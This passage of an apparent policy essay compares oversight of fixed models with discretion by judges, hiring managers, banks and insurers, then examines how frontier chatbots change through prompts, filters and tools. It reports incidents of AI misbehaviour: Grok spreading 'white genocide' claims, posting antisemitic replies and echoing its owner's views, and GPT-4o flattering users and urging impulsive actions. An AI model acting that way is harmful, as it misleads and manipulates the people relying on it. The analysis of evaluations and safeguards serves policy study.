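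This second stage had serious flaws. Coefficients nearly always shift a little when a related variable is added to a regression, and the draft set no minimum size for the shift. The test could also have led insurers to change the wrong part of the system. Suppose underwriters turned down Black applicants more often for no good reason. In the first regression, the coefficient on a credit score that correlates with race would include part of the effect of their decisions. Adding race in the second regression would move that effect to the race variable and change the credit score's coefficient. The insurer might then drop the credit score without changing how its underwriters make decisions. A regulator can detect a disparity without looking inside the system, but fixing it usually requires finding the cause.

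For now, an insurer's duty to act on a disparity is unclear. The act requires the rules to give insurers a reasonable period to remedy a discriminatory model. The current regulation requires insurers to remedy discrimination they detect through the Division's tests, but those tests don't exist yet. The act's general ban on unfair discrimination still applies.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

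New York City has used an outcome measure since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. The auditor must be independent.

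An audit reports impact ratios. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 22.5/30, or 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) examined 116 of these audits and found that they often failed to measure what happened to an employer's own applicants. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to report the share of each group that scored above the median. Those shares could be equal even if an employer that interviews only the top 5% selects very different shares of each group. An audit may also pool data from many employers, so the figures a company publishes might include few or none of its own applicants.

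About 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants. In the audits that reported how many applicants this affected, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if every unidentified applicant belonged to the group in question, an assumption the researchers considered unrealistic. If the unidentified applicants resembled the others, the share below 0.8 was 28%.

The larger problem is that employers mostly decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. One gives the score a weight of 40% and the interview and references 30% each, so it must have the software audited. The other gives the interview 40% and the score and references 30% each, so it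 doesn't need an audit. The score could determine the outcome for many applicants at both companies, and applicants have no way to see the weights.

*Null Compliance* (2024) shows how little the public could learn under this rule. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

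The researchers could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law. A missing audit might mean that a company used no such tool, gave its tool too little weight in decisions for the law to apply, or ignored the law. They called this "null compliance". The missing audits also make the published results hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected were below 0.8, but employers with bad results had a strong reason not to publish them. The law may still have changed some behaviour, since one company said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs.

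In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

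Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. All 32 companies had already published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed employers that had wrongly decided the law did not cover them.

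### Liability and rules for particular uses

Under liability law, courts judge a system by its results after it has caused harm, and nobody has to approve it in advance. An injured person sues, and the court decides whether the company must pay. Under negligence, that person must show that the company took less care than it reasonably should have. Under strict liability, they need only show that the product or activity caused the harm. Either way, the company has a reason to fix whichever part of the system is cheapest to fix.

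In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had applied twice, changing only her date of birth, and got an interview only when she appeared younger. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing. A single pair of applications was so revealing because a fixed rule works the same way every time, whereas it might take hundreds of cases to expose a biased interviewer.

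Lawsuits can also reach software vendors, which have no duties under New York's law. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, as an agent of the employers that used its software.

But the fear of being sued discourages companies from measuring outcomes. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 gives future plaintiffs evidence. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for failing to publish at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. Auditors in a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Colorado avoids this problem by keeping insurers' filings confidential and barring their use in private lawsuits. That may make insurers more candid with the regulator, but it leaves injured customers with less evidence.

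In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works. Liability has an advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs little when nothing goes wrong. It works badly when a company could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million because it can't lose more than it has. It would refuse to spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much expected harm.

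Governments can also set rules in advance for particular uses of a model. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, argued for this in 2024 when he opposed SB 1047, California's bill on frontier models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and said the law should regulate applications because the danger depends on them. A hospital regulator can count missed cancers, but nobody can say what error rate is correct for a model that writes both poems and discharge notes.

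*Null Compliance* recommends a version of this for hiring, in which the rules would cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. This would close the loophole but also remove an incentive for employers to rely less on their tools.

Use-based rules work best when the user is a business that regulators can find. Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a weapon is already breaking the law and won't register the use. The developer, or the company that runs the chatbot, is much better placed to stop them. Also, separate regulators for hospitals, banks and schools might each see a few failures without realising that the same model caused them all.

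### Small numbers and rare disasters

Even when a regulator knows which outcome to count, there may be too few cases to judge a system by. The mammography trial included almost 106,000 women but only about 175 interval cancers, so its results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise in the interval cancer rate. If the true rates were the same as the observed rates, a new trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

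Small employers have the same problem. If a company considers 40 men and 40 women and advances 10 men and 7 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.7, and advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. Pooling data from many employers makes the ratio more stable but hides what any one employer did with the tool.

The groups must also be comparable. The Swedish researchers used random assignment, while Colorado's draft relied on estimated race and a few statistical adjustments. New York doesn't require employers to report bias among human reviewers, so an applicant who sees a poor ratio can't tell whether avoiding the tool would help.

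For very rare events, statisticians use the rule of three. Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent tests. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.001, so the test can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after n tests with no events is about 3/n. (The pharmacy's two-sided interval is stricter and gives about 3.7/n.)

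A service that handles a million conversations a day could pass this test and still give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Three million clean tests would lower the limit to one in a million, or one dangerous answer a day. Neither limit would apply to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works.

Once the chatbot is in use, cases accumulate much faster, but every failure affects a real person. That may be tolerable for a mispriced policy, because the insurer can refund the customer, but not for a catastrophe. If the chance of a disaster were the same every year, ten years without one would still be compatible with an annual risk of about 26%. Regulators can instead count near misses, such as dangerous requests that got past one safeguard before the next one stopped them, but then they have to assume how often a near miss would become a disaster.

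Results also take time. The first women joined the mammography trial in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A chatbot's owner might rewrite its system prompt dozens of times in that period. Testing the chatbot's answers can reveal the effect of an undisclosed prompt, but only the one in use on the day of the test.

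## Does discretion undo an approved model?

The first disagreement among the four views on oversight is factual. Approving a fixed model protects people only if the decisions they receive follow the model or improve on it. Supporters of regulating discretion think staff and standing rules can change the results so much that approval offers little protection. Researchers can test this wherever an organisation records both the model's recommendation and the final decision.

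### Kentucky's judges and the risk score

In 2011 Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. Release without money bail became the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, though a judge could override it by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases.

If judges had followed the recommendations, they would have released about 90% of defendants immediately without money bail, but they released 29%. They changed how they set bail when the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits over the next few years. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After allowing for different trends in different regions, Stevenson found that the law had no effect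 on racial disparities in detention.

So a state can adopt a model, require judges to look at it, and get little of the change it expected. But Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, which also changed other parts of criminal procedure. Her results don't show whether the judges were right to depart from the score in particular cases.

The tool did influence Kentucky's judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases where judges received a recommendation with cases where they did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even where the algorithm's predictions had not changed. Albright thinks a recommendation changes how much a judge risks in making a decision, perhaps because a judge who releases the wrong person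 can point to the recommendation afterwards. Whoever decides which scores lead to a recommendation of release therefore has real power over defendants, even without changing the model.

The two findings are compatible, because a recommendation can sway close cases even if judges decide most cases by habit. Habits also vary from judge to judge. *Judging Risk* found that Virginia's judges differed widely in how they used the state's risk tool for sentencing, despite its national reputation.

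### Most judges do worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether bail judges make better or worse decisions when they override an algorithm's recommendations. It covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

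A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, and such an override isn't evidence of her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are rearrested, a misconduct rate of 17.5%. If 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the algorithm's rate would be 15%, and the judge's choice of whom to release has raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

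Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers fitted a line to the judges' release and misconduct rates, then extended it to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released the whole group.

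By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This implies that the defendants they jailed were, on average, safer than those they released.

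The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and they tended to be fairer as well as more accurate. They overrode it no less often than their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, none of which the algorithm considered. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group, but experience, gender and political party made no clear difference.

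These judges had little information that the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who questions a defendant for half an hour might add more. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably, so a court couldn't give discretion only to the best tenth. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% figure in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

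Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges much better at deciding when to depart from a model. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

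### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring provides a similar test in private companies. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses records from 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work, such as data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The records from after the firms introduced the questionnaire cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

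The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, by which time the firm had paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

They then measured how often each manager made exceptions, counting one each time the manager passed over a better-rated applicant for a worse-rated one. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager passed over five greens for the yellow hire, which makes five exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made 12, the highest possible number, so the manager's exception rate is 5/12, or 42%. Dividing by the maximum allows comparisons between managers with different pools of applicants. The average rate in the study was 22%.

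Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% shorter tenure, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. When managers passed over applicants and then hired them in a later month, the greens stayed 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and the yellows stayed 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired first was only 4%, which could be due to chance.

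The firms did not assign discretion at random, so the managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. The records also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The link between exceptions and shorter tenure held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Exceptions had no clear relation to output per hour, which suggests that managers weren't accepting shorter tenure in exchange for faster workers.

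Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgment may be more valuable in skilled or collaborative work. The recruiters in the study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover their own mistakes. Their exception rates did indicate how good their decisions were, unlike the judges' override rates. An employer could therefore reasonably investigate a manager who made many exceptions, but a court that investigated judges with many overrides would include skilled and unskilled judges alike.

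Overrides are most valuable when the model has gone wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some incorrect scores. Call workers were more likely to override a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, evidently because they had other information about the family that gave them reason to doubt it. An agency that had forbidden overrides to prevent human error would have acted on the faulty scores.

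### Mortgages with and without a loan officer

Discretion over prices is harder to isolate, because few lenders publish what their model would have charged. Researchers have compared traditional lenders, where borrowers often deal with a loan officer, with FinTech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms. By 2019, 45% of the largest American mortgage lenders offered online or app-based loans, according to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. If loan officers' bias causes unequal prices, prices should be less unequal at FinTech lenders.

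*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. They guarantee the loans against default and charge for the risk using a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pose the same credit risk to the lender, so credit risk can't explain a difference in their rates.

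Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more for mortgages than others with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The researchers estimated the cost at more than $450 million a year, including loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, the gap was about the same at FinTech lenders as elsewhere. FinTech lenders had a smaller gap for FHA loans issued between 2009 and 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. A 2019 version of the paper was more favourable to the algorithms, with a gap at FinTech lenders about 40% smaller than at face-to-face lenders.

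Much of the gap remained without a loan officer, so personal contact can't fully explain it. An algorithm may charge more where there is little competition, or where borrowers rarely shop around. But the study can't show how much of the gap at traditional lenders came from discretion. Borrowers who choose to apply online may differ from those who visit a branch, and the two kinds of lender differ in costs and business strategy, so even equal gaps could have different causes.

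The gap itself is also in dispute. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) uses data on discount points, the upfront fees that borrowers can pay for a lower interest rate. In its sample of FHA loans, minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences offset each other. Borrowers of different races were offered the same combinations of rates and points but chose different ones. This weakens any claim that a difference in interest rates alone measures discrimination by a person or an algorithm.

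Loan approvals allow a more direct comparison, because lenders run applications through automated underwriting systems that don't consider race. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data to compare those systems' recommendations with lenders' final decisions. A 2021 draft of the paper noted that lenders often imposed tougher standards than the automated systems. But applicants' measurable risk explained most of the racial difference in denials, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of the remaining gap of one to two percentage points. Lenders could depart from a fixed model, but their departures seem to have added little racial disparity.

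Discretion over price has a worse record in at least one large case. In 2011 Countrywide, once one of the largest American mortgage lenders, agreed to pay $335 million to settle federal claims that it had charged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers higher fees and rates than similar white borrowers. The government alleged that the company set a price from objective credit factors and then let loan officers and brokers vary it. The alleged practice resembles the hardware-store example on a national scale, though the settlement doesn't prove the allegation.

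### Where discretion goes when a rule removes it

Critics of rules often argue that limiting discretion at one point moves it to another, which criminologists call hydraulic displacement. If the critics are right, a regulator who controls the underwriter's credits will find the same favouritism in the choice of affiliate or the handling of claims.

Sentencing guidelines are the standard test case for this question. They give judges a range of sentences based on the offence and the defendant's record. But the prosecutor chooses the charge, which determines the range. Suppose the guidelines set 48 months for burglary and 12 for trespass, and let the judge vary either by 10%. The judge can then change a burglary sentence by about five months in either direction, while a prosecutor who accepts a plea to trespass shortens it by 36 months.

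Minnesota was one of the first states to adopt sentencing guidelines. Data collected for its sentencing commission indicated that a shift of discretion from judges to prosecutors was not inevitable and did not cancel out the reform. *Displaced Discretion?*, a study of the District of Columbia, found some changes in plea bargaining after guidelines were adopted there, but no significant evidence that discretion or disparity had moved to prosecutors.

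A later study, *Weighing the Value of the Bargain* (Vance, Bushway and colleagues, 2019), complicates that result. Most researchers had counted how often prosecutors reduced charges, but this study calculated how much each bargain changed the sentence, using 266 District of Columbia sentences from before the guidelines and 263 from after. Prosecutors bargained at the same rate in both periods, so a count of bargains would have shown no change, but the effect of a bargain on the length of the sentence differed.

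Displacement is easier to find where crossing a threshold brings a much harsher penalty. *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty* (Bjerk, 2005) found that prosecutors were more likely to reduce a felony charge to a misdemeanour when a conviction on the original charge would have triggered a long sentence under a "three strikes" law. Discretion can also make punishments harsher. In 2010 Congress raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2019) found a sharp rise afterwards in cases recorded at or just above 280 grams, and the rise was larger for Black and Hispanic defendants. Officials still had some discretion over the quantity recorded, even though the statute fixed the threshold.

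In *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (2022), Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva found that after losses in states with strict price controls, home insurers raised rates in more lenient states. They ranked states' strictness by how far the rate increases insurers obtained fell short of those they had tried to justify. Over time, rates in both groups of states moved away from the underlying risk. This supports critics' suspicion that homeowners in some states pay for disasters in others, a claim the NAIC's draft white paper rejects. Each state regulator reviews its own filings, so none would easily notice costs shifting between states.

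That study measured the movement of price increases, not of judgments about particular houses. An insurer can also respond by tightening its underwriting guidelines and turning away customers it can't charge enough. Displacement looks like a real risk. Its size depends on how much the people under the new rule stand to gain by avoiding it, and on whether they control another step that produces the same result.

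### Banks that understated their own risk

The studies of judges and hiring managers treat the model as the reliable part of the system and test whether human discretion makes the results worse. The main evidence against that assumption comes from banking. A large bank's required capital depends partly on its own approved models, so the bank can lend more with the same capital if those models predict fewer defaults.

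In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used loan-level data from Germany, where banks introduced these models in stages, to compare loans under the new approach with loans still under the old one. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain underreported it more. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

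In an earlier version of their paper, Behn and colleagues put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Under the international capital formula, a typical company loan (one on which the bank would lose 45% in a default, with two and a half years to run) has a risk weight of about 106% if the default probability is 1.5%, and about 83% if it is 0.75%. With a capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted loans, the bank needs $8.4 million for every $100 million it lends at the higher default probability and $6.6 million at the lower one, so the understated estimate reduces the required capital by more than a fifth.

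Inaccurate predictions could be honest mistakes, since a new model has a short track record. Two findings make that less likely. First, the errors grew with the bank's reward for making them, which honest errors should not do. Second, according to another early version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, loans made under the new approach had lower risk weights but higher default and loss rates, and the banks charged higher interest on them. The banks seem to have priced in a risk that their regulatory models left out.

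So the approved model itself contained discretion. The bank's staff chose the data, the method and the adjustments before the supervisor saw the result, so nobody had to override the model afterwards. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the researchers argued that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Their later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), recommends measures such as leverage ratios, which compare a bank's capital with its total assets regardless of how risky each asset is. It also finds that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant from them.

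A simple ratio gives a bank a reason to choose risky loans over safe ones, because it requires the same capital against both. Regulators have since adopted a compromise in the final international Basel III standards, under which a bank that uses its own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. This floor limits how much a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, even if the supervisor never finds the flaw.

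Unlike a frozen device or a pricing manual, a bank's model also keeps receiving new information about borrowers. Insurers and device makers, like banks, build their own models and profit from approval. But Maryland could check Allstate's proposed prices before any customer paid them, while a supervisor who accepts a bank's predictions must wait to see which borrowers default before making a similar check.

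### From a judge's override to a system prompt

Little of the evidence on overrides applies directly to the instructions AI developers write. A judge decides about one defendant using facts the algorithm lacks, while someone writing a system prompt usually decides about all users in advance, without seeing any of them. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm therefore can't be used to estimate how often a prompt makes a model worse. Companies also write prompts to correct a model's known faults, so many prompts presumably improve it.

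A closer comparison is the risk tool that American immigration officers used when deciding whom to detain, which stopped recommending release on 5 June 2017. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, although those were now much more common. Supervisors offset some of that increase by overruling officers' decisions to release. It would have taken hundreds of separate overrides to match the effect of this one change to the tool.

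A standing instruction is more consistent than a group of people. Most of the bail judges added noise, and a prompt that applies the same rule to everyone would remove much of it. But it would also remove the contribution of the skilled tenth of judges, who noticed things about individuals that no general rule covered, and the protection against a bad rule, because no call worker would be there to question a strange score.

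Suppose each of 62 judges has an independent one-in-ten chance of adopting some harmful rule. About six of them will probably do so. If one person instead writes a prompt for all the same cases, with the same one-in-ten chance of error, the expected number of people affected is the same, but there is a 90% chance that nobody is harmed and a 10% chance that everyone is exposed.

A faulty prompt can also affect many cases much faster than a judge can. The judges in the bail study handled about 610 cases each over three and a half years. A chatbot service with a million conversations a day reaches that number in less than a minute. The company can correct the prompt just as quickly if it notices the fault, whereas a court would have to retrain its judges one by one.

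The evidence on displacement and gaming applies more easily to frontier AI, because it concerns incentives. A developer that needs approval to change its model's weights, but not its prompts, filters or routing, has a reason to make more changes through the unregulated parts. The District of Columbia study suggests that counting those changes would reveal little without measuring what each one does. A developer that chooses its own safety tests has the same motive as a German bank to produce a reassuring result. The bank's error eventually shows up in the default rate on its loans, but a model's tendency to help someone cause a rare catastrophe might not show up until the catastrophe happened.

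## How far a frontier system's behaviour moves while its weights stay fixed

A developer that needs approval only for its weights can still change everything else in the system. The size of that loophole depends on how much of the system's behaviour those other parts control. Since early 2025, developers have published several accounts of prompt and settings changes that went wrong, and researchers have measured the effect of changing one part while keeping the rest fixed.

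### What a developer can change without retraining

The system prompt often has more than one author. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack of instructions in which the model's developer writes the top layer, a business that builds on the model adds its own, and users may save preferences below that. If layers conflict, the higher one should prevail. But whoever writes one layer often can't see the others, so a pharmacy chain could add a rule that contradicts one it has never read.

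The filters that block dangerous requests or answers are often smaller models themselves. The developer can make a filter stricter or looser by changing a threshold, much as a hospital adjusts an alarm. Routing might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, so two customers of the same chatbot can get answers from different weights. Tools can let the model search the web, run code or send an email.

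Reasoning effort controls how much working the model writes out before it answers. More effort usually improves the answer but takes longer and costs more.

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Cutting it from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size, so it can run on cheaper hardware. This compression, called quantization, rounds every weight, so it would change the file's fingerprint even though no training has taken place. But matching fingerprints don't guarantee that two computers run the model at the same precision, because computers with identical files can still do their arithmetic differently.

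A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do. It doesn't alter any answer by itself, but the company uses it to decide what the filters should block and which accounts to close.

### One model, many systems

Anyone with access to a model can build many different systems from it by choosing a prompt, filters, tools and settings. Nobody can test the model alone, because it produces nothing without some input and a method for turning its predictions into text. A test therefore scores only one of the systems that could be built from the model.

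S(m), the set of systems that can be built from model m without changing its weights, is very large. Five prompts, three filter settings, two routing rules, four sets of tools, three effort levels and two numerical precisions already give 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 systems, and the number of possible prompts has no practical limit.

When evaluators measure an ability, they usually want the highest score. A developer that wants to show its model is good at mathematics tries several prompts and reports the best result, so the published figure is close to the maximum of φ(s) over the systems the test allows. People who test for dangerous abilities also look for the maximum, because they want to know the most harm anyone could do with the model.

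If such a search finds that no system in S(m) can pass the danger limit, that finding should still hold after the prompt changes, because the system with the new prompt was already in S(m).

Suppose evaluators score a model out of 100 on how well it guides a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the highest score allowed is 30. They try four prompts, which score 8, 11, 19 and 14, and report the highest, 19. The company later gives its chatbot a friendlier tone. This is unlikely to raise the score above 19, because the evaluators were already trying to get as much help as possible out of the model, while the company was only trying to change its tone.

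The evaluators may have missed a prompt that would have scored 25, so they need a margin below the limit. New tools are a bigger worry. If the company connects the chatbot to a search engine for laboratory manuals, it adds systems to S(m) that nobody could have tested earlier. The maximum over this larger set can't be lower than before, and it might be 35.

This argument also assumes the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the model could score 60 and passed only because a filter blocked its answers, the result reflects the filter as much as the weights, and the model could fail if the filter were loosened.

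Evaluators test ordinary conduct, such as whether a chatbot flatters people or repeats stereotypes, on a typical system rather than in the worst case. Almost any model will flatter its users if the prompt tells it to, so a worst-case test would fail nearly every model and reveal little about any of them. If the typical system flatters users in 2% of its answers, that figure applies only to that system. The same model with another prompt might do so in 1% or 20%.

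An insurer's pricing model has a much smaller S(m) because it does one job with a fixed list of inputs, so Maryland's regulators could get a price for every existing policy. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators built their testing requirements around models of this kind. With a general-purpose model, changes in prompting or fine-tuning (a further, usually short, round of training) can markedly change its behaviour, even on what looks like the same task. They conclude that regulators should focus on uses and their effects. They draw on earlier research and report no new measurements, but developers' own accounts contain several examples.

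### Grok's faulty instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025 users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt about ignoring sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. They could do so because xAI let users read the prompt.

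At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok on X without authorisation. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, such as one about why business software is hard to replace. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said the change had bypassed its review of prompt edits. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop staff from editing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or publish the altered text.

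These promises did not prevent a worse failure. On the evening of 7 July, an xAI update to code that fed into Grok brought old instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler, for 16 hours, according to Maginative. xAI later removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

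xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. Willison (2025), who writes a weblog on software and AI, quotes the three lines that the company blamed. One called for blunt answers and no fear of offending people who are "politically correct". Another asked Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that the lines had put engagement ahead of Grok's core values, and that matching the tone led it to continue any hate speech already in the thread.

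An examiner who read those lines would probably have questioned the first and passed the other two. Plenty of call centres tell staff to match a customer's tone. The problem came from combining the lines with this model and threads full of hateful posts, so testing the prompt on such threads would have been a much better check than reading it.

A week later xAI edited the prompt again to fix two faults in its new model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of both. When users asked for Grok's opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The second fault did not require any change by the developer, because a model that can search the web can give different answers when the web changes, even if its weights, prompt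 and settings stay the same.

### GPT-4o's flattery came from new weights

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery to retraining. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

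A regulator that required approval for new weights would have had a chance to examine this update, but might still have approved it. OpenAI's own tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A rule requiring approval for every prompt edit would have delayed the quicker of the two repairs.

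The prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's fuller account, published three days later, focuses on training and doesn't list that message as a cause. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both training and prompts. Users received the new weights and the launch prompt together, so the public record can't show how much of the flattery came from each.

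### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, is a cleaner example. Users complained in March and April 2026 that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Neither the underlying weights nor the API was the cause, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also notes.

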